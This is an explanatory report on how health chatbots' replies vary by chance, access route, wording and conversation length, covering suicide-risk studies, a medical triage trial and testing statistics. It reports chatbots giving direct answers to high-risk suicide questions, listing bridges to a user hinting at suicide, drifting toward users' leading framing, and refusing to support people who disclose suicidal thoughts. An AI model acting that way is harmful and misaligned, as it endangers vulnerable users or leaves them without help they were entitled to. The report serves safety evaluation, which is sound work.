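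Some of the variation may come from grading errors, changes on the company's side and web searches by some of the apps. But in 37 of the 300 combinations of question, chatbot and access route, the less common kind of reply came up at least ten times in 100, which occasional grading errors would not easily explain.

### The gap between app and API

Overall, 77.4 percent of API replies were direct, compared with 62.2 percent of app replies. For the riskiest questions, the access route often affected whether a reply was direct much more than chance did. Claude answered one very-high-risk question directly in all 100 tries through the API and in none of the 100 tries in its app, so repeating the question through one route would not have shown how Claude responded through the other.

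| Chatbot (model) | High risk, API | High risk, app | Very high risk, API | Very high risk, app |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.3) | 61.4% | 40.6% | 0.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.6) | 95.4% | 60.6% | 48.2% | 0% |
| Gemini (3 Flash Preview) | 64.8% | 85.2% | 15.8% | 14.3% |
| Grok (4.1 Fast) | 98.8% | 17.6% | 43.0% | 2.7% |
| Llama (4 Scout) | 80.0% | 37.8% | 16.7% | 0.2% |

Companies add their own instructions and safeguards to their apps, and these probably explain much of the gap between the API and app rates. Cantor and colleagues could not separate their effects, partly because OpenAI and Meta do not publish the instructions their apps use. A clinic that builds a chatbot on an API does not automatically get the app's protections, so tests of the consumer app are weak evidence of how the clinic's product will behave. The researchers expect products with their own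 instructions to have rates between those of the API and the app.

The apps were sometimes less cautious than the APIs. ChatGPT's app answered very-high-risk questions directly 35 times in 600 tries, compared with once through the API, and Gemini's app answered high-risk questions more often than its API did.

A few questions also account for most of the direct replies at very high risk. Three of the six questions asked outright how to make an attempt succeed, and they got three direct replies in 3,000 tries across both routes. The other three were phrased as factual questions about related information and got 878. In the apps, one question drew 125 of the 138 direct replies, and 83 of those came from Gemini. The average for a risk level can therefore differ widely from the rate for a particular question.

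### How the results changed between model versions

The 30 questions come from a 2025 study by McBain and colleagues, who asked three models each question 100 times. The researchers ran the study through APIs in October 2024, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*. None of the models answered any of the very-high-risk questions directly. Live Science reported in *'Extremely alarming': ChatGPT and Gemini respond to high-risk questions about suicide* that ChatGPT answered high-risk questions directly 78 percent of the time, Claude 69 percent and Gemini 20 percent.

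The models did not clearly distinguish the intermediate risk levels. In *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of 11 studies, Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026) note that the odds of a direct reply to low-, medium- and high-risk questions did not differ statistically from the odds for very-low-risk ones.

Newer models were not consistently more cautious. Through the API, Claude's rate of direct replies to very-high-risk questions rose from zero in 2024 to 48.2 percent in 2026, and Gemini's rose from zero to 15.8 percent. However, the models compared were not always close equivalents. For example, the ChatGPT model in the 2024 test was GPT-4o mini, which is small and cheap.

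In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) ran the same questions through the API on three OpenAI models. GPT-5 gave direct replies to 33.6 percent of high-risk questions, GPT-5.1 to 78.8 percent and GPT-5.2 to 56.2 percent. GPT-5.1 also answered one very-high-risk question directly in 81 percent of tries, while GPT-5 never answered it. An operator that switches versions may therefore see a bigger change than chance produces within one version. The 2026 app results can go out of date just as easily, since companies update their apps often and without notice.

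### Direct answers that help and refusals that harm

A direct answer can be safe. In one of the medium-risk questions, someone with suicidal thoughts asks for advice. A reply that urges the person to seek help at once and gives a crisis line number counts as direct, and it is what a clinician would want. The judge recorded only whether a reply was direct, not how dangerous it was, so a direct reply to a question about lethality could be a detailed answer or a brief fact followed by a crisis number.

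The chatbots included a referral to a crisis service or mental-health professional in 67.5 percent of their direct replies to high- and very-high-risk questions. The share was 73.9 percent in the apps and 64.4 percent through the API. The other third of direct replies gave specific information without a referral.

Refusing can also do harm. Grok had the lowest rate of direct replies of any app. It gave no direct reply in 100 tries when a person with suicidal thoughts asked for advice, and none when asked what to recommend to someone with such thoughts. It answered a request for good online resources only 53 times. Cantor and colleagues give an example of an indirect reply to the person asking for advice, in which the chatbot apologises, says it cannot help with self-harm, and points to another organisation. Someone who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts may take that as a rejection.

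In the Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling?*, McBain similarly said he thought a chatbot should acknowledge how difficult the situation sounds and give the person a hotline number, rather than announce that it can't engage with the subject.

A hotline number may not be enough either. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) cites interviews with adults who had used chatbots during a crisis. The chatbots had referred them to a crisis line, but none reported using one, and some found the referral distressing. The researchers work for Crisis Text Line, a crisis service, so they have no obvious reason to play down the value of such services.

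Some indirect replies were not safety decisions. One was a cheerful message that a web search had found nothing, followed by an offer to rephrase the question. The judge counted it the same way as a careful refusal. The apps' lower rate of direct replies is therefore a mixed result. Direct replies to questions about lethality fell from 47.7 percent through the API to 23.9 percent in the apps, which is probably an improvement. But those to questions seeking support also fell, from 91.2 to 72.4 percent, mostly because of Grok.

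### The chance that at least one person gets a direct answer

Grok's app directly answered one very-high-risk question in 16 of 100 tries. A single person who asks it will probably not get a direct answer, but the chance that somebody does rises quickly with the number of people who ask. If each has a 16 percent chance of a direct answer, each has an 84 percent chance of avoiding one. For ten people,

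chance of at least one direct answer = 1 − 0.84¹⁰ ≈ 0.83

or about 83 percent. With only four people, the chance is already slightly above one half. The 16 percent is itself an estimate from 100 tries, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 24 percent. That would put the chance for ten people between about 65 and 94 percent.

The calculation assumes that the tries are independent, so one person's result does not change the chances for the next. Broadwater makes the same assumption but warns that real replies may be correlated, for instance because of temporary conditions on the server. In an extreme case, the app might make a new decision each day and give it to everyone. The chance that at least one of ten people gets a direct answer on a given day would then be 16 percent instead of 83 percent, but if one person got a direct answer, all ten would. The average number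 of direct answers is 1.6 in both cases.

All ten people would also have to send the same prompt, so the 16 percent may not apply to someone who asks again in the same conversation.

Much smaller failure probabilities add up in the same way. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five open models, 10,000 times each at temperature 1. With a single try at temperature zero, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6 percent of the requests. Over the 10,000 tries, 74.0 percent of the requests got at least one harmful reply. For Olmo 3 7B, the most cautious of the five, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

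With so many tries, even a very accurate judge could produce false alarms. If it marked one harmless reply in 10,000 as harmful, about 63 percent of requests would get at least one false alarm even from a perfectly safe model. But Olmo's 17.9 percent suggests the judge's false alarm rate was much lower, at most about one in 50,000. If the judge was equally accurate on Llama's replies, false alarms can explain only a small part of the 74 percent.

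## How users' wording and the course of a conversation change replies

Sending the same prompt many times shows how much a chatbot's replies vary by chance, but real users describe the same problem in different words. They leave out facts, ask leading questions, or mention something important only after several messages. The chatbot's earlier replies also become part of the prompt, so a chance difference in the first reply can affect all the later ones.

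### How real messages vary

A test question usually contains every fact needed to answer it, but a patient may not know which facts to mention. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversation about gallstones in which the user never told the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

Users also differ in tone. One person plays down a chest pain that another describes with exclamation marks. Some ask leading questions. A patient who hopes a treatment will work may ask whether it is safe, while one who distrusts it may ask whether it is dangerous.

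Other messages hint at a danger without naming it. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) describes a test message in which a user mentions losing a job and then asks for a list of tall bridges. Many people would suspect suicidal thoughts. GPT-5, instructed to act as a therapist, replied with a list of bridges.

People may also disclose suicidal thoughts gradually. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, explain that someone may begin with insomnia or hopelessness and say more only after several exchanges, out of shame or to test whether they can trust the chatbot. The early messages might justify alarm when read together, even if no single one does.

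### The Oxford trial

Bean and colleagues tested in a randomised trial whether chatbots help ordinary people decide what to do about a medical problem. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

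The researchers then asked 1,298 adults in the UK to play the patient. They randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Participants chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered. Each of the four groups completed 600 scenarios.

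The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, 60 times per model and scenario.

| Model | Right level of care, alone | Relevant condition, alone | Relevant condition mentioned in conversations with participants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants who used the models did much worse than the models alone. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2 percent. The control group chose the right level of care about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

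Much of the loss in accuracy came after the chatbot had replied. On average, the models named a relevant condition 95 percent of the time when given the whole scenario and 69 percent of the time in conversations, a drop of about 26 percentage points. Participants' final answers named one at least 34 points less often than the conversations did. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34 percent were correct, and participants were barely better than chance at picking the right ones. A failure probability covers only the chatbot's reply, so it doesn't count cases where a user draws the wrong conclusion from an acceptable reply.

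To see what was going wrong, the researchers read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the user's first message contained only part of the information needed. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked.

The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) attributed about half of the mistakes to user error. That seems harsh, because patients often can't tell which symptoms matter. Bean and colleagues point out that doctors interview patients for this reason, and argue that chatbots for patients will need the same skill.

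The models also made mistakes. One gave too much weight to the words "Saudi Arabia" in a user's message, although the country had little to do with the case. Another recommended an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation.

### Two descriptions of a brain haemorrhage

In one example from the trial, two participants had the same scenario, a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

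The two messages were similar, but only the participant who got the correct advice had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is a typical warning sign of this kind of bleeding. That difference might explain the different replies, but the other reply was still bad, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, which is also an emergency.

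Chance might also explain the difference, since each participant saw only one reply. GPT-4o might have told the first participant to go to hospital on half of all tries. Running each message 100 times would show how much of the difference came from the wording.

### Why benchmarks and simulated users missed the problem

Developers often test a model's medical knowledge with benchmarks, standard sets of questions with known answers. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models' scores poorly predicted how well participants would do with the same model. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on the questions about a condition, while fewer than 20 percent of its users got the matching scenario right.

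Simulated users were also a poor substitute for real ones, because they did better than people. The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations, ten for each combination of model and scenario. The simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3 percent of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time.

The simulated patients were also far more uniform than real users. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose a wrong one. Their results poorly predicted which scenarios would cause trouble for real users. When simulated patients using GPT-4o did 10 points better on one scenario than on another, real users did only about 3 points better on average. For naming conditions, the simulated patients' results had no relationship to those of real users.

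A likely reason is that the simulated patients were all the same model given the same description. The model was told to use everyday language, but the details it mentioned would have varied less than those mentioned by 1,298 different people.

### Whether newer models do better

The trial ran from August to October 2024, so its models are now old. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Star that current models are significantly better at health questions and that the company has retired its model that was tested in the trial. Bean and colleagues also expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but they are unsure whether real users would benefit.

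Trials with newer models have not settled the matter. The closest is *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), a study offered to 5,960 US adults through Google's health app. It compared a chatbot with minimal instructions to two versions of an assistant that takes users through set steps to prepare for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the structured conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to the patient, and users of those versions more often felt prepared. Safety ratings were similarly high for all three. The study did not measure whether users chose the right level of care, which the Oxford participants had trouble doing.

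Structured questions helped people judge how urgent a case was in an earlier trial, *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*. Participants judged a case, consulted either ChatGPT or the symptom checker Ada, and judged it again. Their accuracy rose from 53.2 to 64.5 percent with Ada but stayed about the same with ChatGPT (54.8 percent before and 54.2 percent after).

In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) gave 45 complete cases to each of 22 ChatGPT models ten times, with no users involved. The best model, o1-mini, was right 74 percent of the time, and newer models were not better overall.

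Newer models can still overlook gaps in what a user has told them. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) cut off the second half of the user's final message. In one case, this left GPT-5.5 with little more than a request for a three-month plan for mild postpartum depression. The model wrote a detailed plan without clearly acknowledging that important information might be missing. Because this is a selected example, it doesn't show how often the failure happens.

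### Informal wording and irrelevant details

Informal wording may do less damage than missing facts. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 60 medical cases. The researchers used a language model to rewrite each case as a patient might put it, without adding or removing facts. A doctor checked the rewrites, and the researchers replaced eight that had changed the urgency or the content.

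Ordinary language had small and mixed effects when the prompts included all the facts. When the models had to choose one of four levels of urgency, they were right 84.4 percent of the time with the patient's wording and 81.8 percent with the original prompts. The wording may not be the reason for this improvement, because the original prompts also contained other exam-style instructions, such as a ban on clarifying questions. When the models could answer the patient's wording freely, they were right 78.7 percent of the time, slightly less often than with the original prompts. Some of that drop may come from the grading, because judge models had to convert each free answer into one of the four levels.

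The instructions around a message can matter more. In a separate test with an asthma emergency, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 25 tries when it could answer freely, but in four of 25 when it had to pick a letter from A to D. Gemini 3.1 Pro's count fell from 25 to zero. Two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats.

Adding facts, even true ones, can also make replies worse. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 cases, using 16 versions of each that varied details such as the patient's race and sex.

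In one case, a 27-year-old had been having suicidal thoughts and had considered a specific method. ChatGPT Health displayed a banner with a crisis line in all 16 versions that described only the symptoms. When the researchers added normal results from routine blood tests, which do not make a suicidal person safer, the banner appeared in none of the 16. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The tool was therefore consistent with and without the test results, but the user had no way of knowing that including them would remove the banner.

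Reassurance from other people had a smaller effect. In borderline cases, where doctors accepted either of two levels of urgency, the recommendation shifted in 13.3 percent of replies when the message mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms, compared with 3.3 percent when it did not. The doctors still accepted nearly all of the shifted recommendations, and the effect was not significant in clear-cut cases.

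### Tone and gender

In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues at MIT (2026) compared whether models and doctors change their advice when only the patient's tone or gender changes. They collected medical cases from sources including exam questions and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the cases by swapping the patient's gender, removing it, or making the tone more uncertain or more colourful.

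The team's earlier project, *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), gives an idea of the two tones. Its instructions for uncertain language were to use hedges such as "kind of" and "maybe", and those for colourful language were to use exclamations such as "wow" and intensifiers such as "really".

For the new benchmark, ten doctors and five models answered three yes-or-no questions about each case: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed to be seen in person, and whether they needed a test, referral or other medical resource. An answer was correct if it matched the majority view of three doctors on the original version. No doctor saw two versions of the same case. Each model answered three times and its majority answer was used, which reduces the effect of random sampling.

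On the original cases, GPT-4o was 91.7 percent accurate, slightly above the doctors' 90.5 percent. A colourful tone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 points and Qwen2.5 32B's by 15.9. MedGemma 27B, which started with the lowest accuracy, never lost more than 3.6 points.

Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the doctors did, and the rewrites often made this worse. Many of the models' errors would therefore lead to wasted appointments and tests. But some rewrites made Qwen more likely to give harmful advice about managing at home.

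A change of tone can change the medical facts, because someone who writes that a pain is "really, really bad" may be describing a worse pain. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only cases where most doctors gave the same answer to both versions. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, across the four kinds of rewrite.

| | Manage at home | In-person visit | Test or referral |
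| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| MedGemma 27B | −3.7 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −4.6 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| GPT-4o | −2.2 | −6.0 | −2.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −6.9 | −16.3 | −15.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | −0.7 | −12.5 | −19.5 |

The doctors' answers in this table are steady partly because the researchers kept only the cases where the doctors' majority had not changed. The models' losses are more informative. Two of the five models lost more than 12 points on visits and on tests, in cases where most doctors saw no reason to change their advice. However, two versions of a case can differ medically even when doctors give the same yes-or-no answer to both.

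All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer systems may be less sensitive, so these figures shouldn't be applied to the chatbots of late 2026. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of a patient's race or sex on ChatGPT Health's recommendations, although their test was too small to rule one out.

### Leading questions

Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, measured how much a leading question changes a reply and compared this with how much the reply varies anyway. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same summaries of clinical trials with either a positive or a negative question about the treatment, for example whether it works for anxiety or whether it does not work.

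A judge model labelled each reply's stated effect of the treatment on the medical outcome as higher, lower, the same or uncertain. Two replies counted as agreeing if they got the same label. The researchers also ran the positive question twice to see how often two replies to an identical prompt agreed.

Pairs of replies to the identical question disagreed 23.8 percent of the time, and pairs of replies to oppositely framed questions disagreed 28.0 percent of the time. About 85 percent of the disagreement was therefore present without any change in framing. Researchers who asked each version only once might have attributed all of it to the framing.

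Random sampling probably doesn't account for all of the 23.8 percent, because the judge can label similar replies differently. Two replies can also count as disagreeing without giving opposite advice. If one is labeled "uncertain" and the other "the same", a patient might take much the same message from both.

Yun and colleagues also did not run the negative question twice, so it is unclear whether replies to negative questions vary more from run to run than replies to positive ones. If they do, perhaps because negative questions are confusing, the two sets of replies would agree less often even if the models were not leaning towards what the user expected.

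Using plain rather than technical language made no clear difference. Replies to an identical question agreed 75.5 percent of the time in plain language and 76.1 percent in technical language, and framing had a similar effect in both. But in a real chatbot, the search step uses the patient's own words to find documents, so plain or leading wording could bring up different ones. The test excluded that effect by giving the models the same summaries each time.

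Framing affected replies more when the user kept pressing. In a four-message version, the user first asked how effective a treatment was, then mentioned a friend's good experience and positive testimonials online. In the third message, the user asked the chatbot to confirm that the treatment was safe, and in the last, thanked it for recommending the treatment. Another version used negative framing instead.

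| | Same framing | Opposite framing | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single questions | 75.4% | 72.4% | 3.0 points |
| Four-message conversations | 78.4% | 70.7% | 7.7 points |

The reversed framing accounted for about a tenth of the disagreement in single questions and about a quarter in conversations. The gap grew as the conversation went on for all but two models, one of which was GPT-5.1.

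### How a chance difference persists

Suppose two people type the same first message and random sampling gives them different replies. If both then type the same second message, their prompts still differ, because each contains a different first reply. Turning off sampling after the first reply would not remove that difference.

The reply also affects what the user writes next. For example, the person with the sudden headache might forget to say it was sudden. If the first reply includes a question about how quickly the pain began, the user says so and the chatbot recommends an ambulance. If the first reply suggests rest, the user may go to bed without ever mentioning the most important fact. The same message from the same person can lead to either outcome because the chatbot's reply is drawn at random.

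Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that in the four cases that were clear emergencies, 60 percent of the free-text replies made more urgent care depend on something the patient was supposed to check or report. Whether such a reply leads to the right care depends on the next message.

In a conversation, the model's earlier replies affect which prompts it receives later, so an operator can't estimate how often a prompt occurs entirely separately from how likely the model is to fail on it.

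Persistence can also make a long run of failures much more likely. Suppose a user hints at suicidal thoughts in three messages in a row, and the chatbot has a 20 percent chance of missing a hint. If each reply were independent, the chance of missing all three would be

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

or 0.8 percent. But after one miss, the conversation so far may look like an ordinary chat about sleep. If that raises the chance of missing each later hint to 70 percent, the chance of missing all three is

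0.2 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.098

or about 10 percent, which is 12 times as high. The numbers are invented, but they show why multiplying failure probabilities from separate tests can make a conversation look much safer than it is.

Later messages in a conversation can correct a chatbot's mistakes or lead it to make new ones. In the Oxford trial, Llama 3 misinterpreted one participant's symptoms of kidney stones, but the participant's later messages led it back to the right answer. In two of the 30 conversations that the researchers read, the model's first suggestions were correct, but it added wrong ones after the user gave more details.

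### Suicide risk revealed over five messages

Liu and colleagues tested whether chatbots notice a growing risk of suicide when the user reveals it gradually. They wrote eight scripts of five messages each, starting with general distress and ending with immediate danger. Four scripts stated the risk more and more openly, and the other four used hints, farewells or denials that didn't fit the rest of the story. In July and August 2026, they ran the scripts on ChatGPT (GPT-5.6 Sol), Gemini (3.5 Flash) and Doubao (Seed2.1), a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance.

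They presented each script in three ways. In the isolated format, the chatbot received only the latest message, in a new conversation. In the combined format, it received all the user's messages so far in a single prompt, with an instruction to consider all of them. In the ordinary format, it received the messages one at a time, with its replies in between.

Three experts decided in advance how urgent the advice needed to be at each point and by which message the chatbot had to recommend outside help. An intervention counted as timely if the chatbot made a clear, sufficiently urgent recommendation by that message, with no major safety error. Three chatbots and eight scripts gave 24 results for each format.

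| Format | Timely intervention | Appropriate help by message 3 | By message 4 | By message 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isolated | 10 of 24 (42%) | 1 | 9 | 15 |
| Combined | 21 of 24 (88%) | 11 | 21 | 21 |
| Ordinary | 12 of 24 (50%) | 1 | 10 | 13 |

The chatbots intervened in time much less often in the ordinary format than in the combined format, although the user gave them the same information in both. In the ordinary format, they did little better than chatbots that had seen only the latest message.

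The combined format gathered the evidence in one place and included an instruction to use it, and either could explain the better result. The chatbots' own earlier replies might also have set a calm tone that later replies kept to, which would be an example of an early reply's effect persisting. Liu and colleagues say that their design cannot separate these causes. A cleaner test would change only whether the earlier replies were included.

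The effect of the format also varied widely between chatbots. In the ordinary conversation, Doubao intervened in time in seven fewer of the eight scripts than in the combined format, Gemini in three fewer, and ChatGPT in one more. With only eight scripts per chatbot, the results for Gemini and ChatGPT could easily be due to chance. The overall difference is more convincing because the ordinary format did worse in seven of the eight scripts and equally well in the other.

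The combined format may also have led to more false alarms. In four further scripts, the user was very distressed but not suicidal. The chatbots wrongly identified a suicide risk in 13 of 60 replies in the combined format, compared with 11 in ordinary conversations and 7 in the isolated format. These differences are too small to be conclusive.

Chance also affected when the chatbots intervened. The researchers reran two of the scripts on every chatbot in every format, with the temperature set as low as each platform allowed. The user's messages were identical, but the first appropriate intervention came at a different point in 4 of the 18 reruns.

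The scripts also left out some of the unpredictability of real conversations, because the user's next message stayed the same whatever the chatbot said. If the chatbot asked directly about suicide, the next scripted message might not answer the question. A real person might have answered it and revealed the danger sooner, or been put off by a clumsy reply and stopped writing. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) raises a similar problem with medical scripts, which provide the decisive facts at set points even if the chatbot never asks for them.

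### Long conversations

The conversations that worry clinicians most are much longer than five messages. Morrin and colleagues, most of them psychiatrists or researchers in psychiatry, describe a minority of users who seem to drift into delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, often across hundreds of exchanges. In April 2025, a 16-year-old in California died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT that included more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. The chatbot allegedly gave him harmful instructions at the end.

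Microsoft temporarily limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot in 2023 after finding that longer ones were more likely to stray from the intended tone. According to Morrin and colleagues, OpenAI has admitted that its models' safeguards are less reliable in longer conversations.

In October 2025, OpenAI published a test of how replies change over conversations of up to 40 turns about suicide and self-harm. The August version of GPT-5 gave a smaller share of desirable replies as conversations went on, while the October version was more stable. In December 2025, Anthropic published results from conversations of apparently about 15 turns, but it gave only overall scores, which can't show whether replies got worse during a conversation.

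These tests are better evidence that a conversation's length itself weakens safeguards than the individual tragedies are. People who write to a chatbot for months may be in more trouble to begin with, so their conversations could go badly more often even if the chatbot's reliability never changed. A test can avoid this problem by varying the number of earlier messages while keeping the final request the same.

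The decline may have several causes. Models can get worse at using information as their input gets longer, an effect called context rot. Morrin and colleagues also cite research in which chatbots' relationship-building behaviour, such as expressing empathy or talking about a bond with the user, usually first appeared after the second turn and then increased. The gap that Yun and colleagues found widened over four messages, which suggests that persistent users can also gradually lead a model towards the answer they want.

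Long use of a chatbot can harm a person even when every reply would pass a safety check. The person may lose sleep, withdraw from friends and think about little except the chatbot, yet a failure rate that counts unacceptable replies would be zero. Morrin and colleagues therefore want researchers to assess whole conversations and to follow what happens to the people in them, including how certain they become of their beliefs and how they sleep afterwards.

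## What testing before release can establish

Before release, an operator can try only some of the messages users might send and sees only a few of the possible replies to each. What it learns depends on how it chooses the messages, how often it repeats each one, and how accurately people or programs grade the replies.

### What one reply per question shows

In many tests of health chatbots, researchers ask each question once. In *Freely accessible large language models for parent education in pediatric immune thrombocytopenia*, Dinç, Akay and Ates (2026) tested three chatbots with 40 questions from parents about a childhood disorder in which a shortage of platelets causes bruising and bleeding. A volunteer put each question to each chatbot once, and three clinicians graded the replies. Gemini 3 Flash gave two unsafe replies, one about autoimmune tests and one about the measles, mumps and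 rubella vaccine. GPT-5.3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave none.

The two failures show that Gemini can give bad advice on those questions. The 38 passes are weaker evidence, because a question that gets an unsafe reply one time in 20 will pass a single try 95 percent of the time.

Two failures in 40 is a rate of 5 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true rates that fit the result) runs from 0.6 to 16.9 percent. Dinç and colleagues therefore don't conclude that Gemini is less safe than the others, and they acknowledge that their test cannot precisely estimate how often unsafe replies occur.

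### How to divide a test between prompts and repeats

To estimate a failure rate, a tester can pick n prompts, run each one k times and work out the share of replies that fail. Chance affects this share in two ways. A different set of prompts might have been easier or harder, and the same prompts might have got different replies. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how the two effects add up:

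variance of the estimated failure rate = B/n + W/(nk)

B, the between-prompt variance, measures how much the failure probability differs between prompts. W, the within-prompt variance, measures how much the outcome varies across repeated runs of the same prompt, averaged over all prompts. The square root of the total is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate.

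Suppose one prompt in five fails half the time and the others never fail. The failure rate is 10 percent, and the variances are

B = 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.1)² + 0.8 × (0 − 0.1)² = 0.04

W = 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05

If the tester can afford to grade 1,000 replies, the standard error depends on how many different prompts they come from.

| Prompts | Runs per prompt | Variance | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
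| 1,000 | 1 | 0.00009 | 0.9 points |
| 500 | 2 | 0.00013 | 1.1 points |
| 100 | 10 | 0.00045 | 2.1 points |
| 10 | 100 | 0.00405 | 6.4 points |

The estimate would usually land between 8 and 12 percent with 1,000 different prompts, but it could easily be 6 or 14 percent with 100. The number of replies is the same in every row, so W/(nk) stays the same and only B/n grows as the number of prompts falls. For estimating an overall rate, a new prompt is therefore always at least as useful as another run of an old one.

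Running each prompt several times helps when an operator has no more prompts to add, perhaps because a clinician has to write each one and decide what a good reply would be. With 100 prompts, running each one ten times instead of once reduces the standard error from 3.0 to 2.1 points, but no number of runs can bring it below 2.0. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured this limit on programming tests. Results for a given problem were so similar from run to run (a correlation of 0.59 to 0.95, depending on the model) that unlimited repeats could remove at most 41 percent of the variance, and only about 5 percent for some models.

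Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to eliminate W unless the chatbot will also run at zero. In the example above, each prompt that fails half the time would either always fail or always pass at zero. If half of them always failed, W would fall to zero but B would rise from 0.04 to 0.09, so a single run would be no more precise than before and repeats would no longer help.

### Why similar prompts count for less

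The formula assumes that the tester draws each prompt independently. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) examined the effect of shared templates, using school maths problems that exist in many versions with different details filled in. A model's score typically varied by 2.7 points from one draw of 100 problems to the next when each problem came from a different template, and by 9.2 points when the 100 problems came from ten templates with ten versions each.

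Under a standard formula from survey research, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions of each template and ρ is the correlation between problems from the same template. Here m was 10 and ρ was 0.74, so the variance grew by a factor of about 7.7, and the 100 related problems gave about as much information as 13 unrelated ones. Programming tasks from the same software project were much less correlated, with a ρ of about 0.03, so 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 unrelated ones.

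Ten versions of a question about a landlord changing the locks therefore probably provide less information than ten separate questions. They may provide more than ten versions of a maths problem, since Angell and colleagues found that rewording can greatly change the chance of a harmful reply. An operator could check this by measuring ρ in a small trial.

### Comparing two versions of a chatbot

An operator that changes its model or instructions wants to know whether the new version is safer than the old one. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) recommends running both versions on the same prompts and comparing the results prompt by prompt. Prompts that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another, so much of the variance between prompts cancels out in the comparison. The remaining variance comes mostly from differences between a model's answers to the same prompt, and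 the operator can reduce it by running each prompt several times and averaging the results.

Wang combined this method with repeats on a 164-question programming test, which reduced the smallest statistically significant difference from about 11 points to between 2 and 4. All the tests measured correctness rather than safety, and safety failures are usually rarer than wrong answers.

Comparisons are much harder when failures are rare. In *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how well models adapt to a user's state, human raters found six safety failures in 72 cases with added instructions and one in 72 without them. The difference may be due to chance, because its confidence interval runs from −0.6 to 15.7 percentage points, which includes zero. If an update doubled a failure rate from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, an operator would need about 23,500 independent conversations with each version for an 80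 percent chance of detecting the change.

### Finding prompts with unstable replies

The test with 1,000 prompts gives the better estimate of the failure rate, but it can't show which prompts are unstable. About 200 of its prompts fail half the time. On a single run, about 100 of these would pass, and the tester couldn't distinguish them from the 800 that never fail. If the tester runs each prompt ten times, an unstable prompt has less than a one in 1,000 chance of passing every time.

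How often a prompt fails can help the operator decide what to fix. A prompt that always fails may point to a missing page in the operator's documents, while one that fails half the time may mean the chatbot needs clearer instructions.

The less often a prompt fails, the more runs it takes to see a failure. A prompt that fails one time in 20 has a 60 percent chance of passing ten runs in a row, and it takes 59 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. A few runs are enough to find a chatbot's usual verdict, as Larsen's results suggest, but they can miss rare ones. An operator could run a large set of prompts once each to estimate the overall failure rate, and repeat only the prompts where a bad reply would do the most harm.

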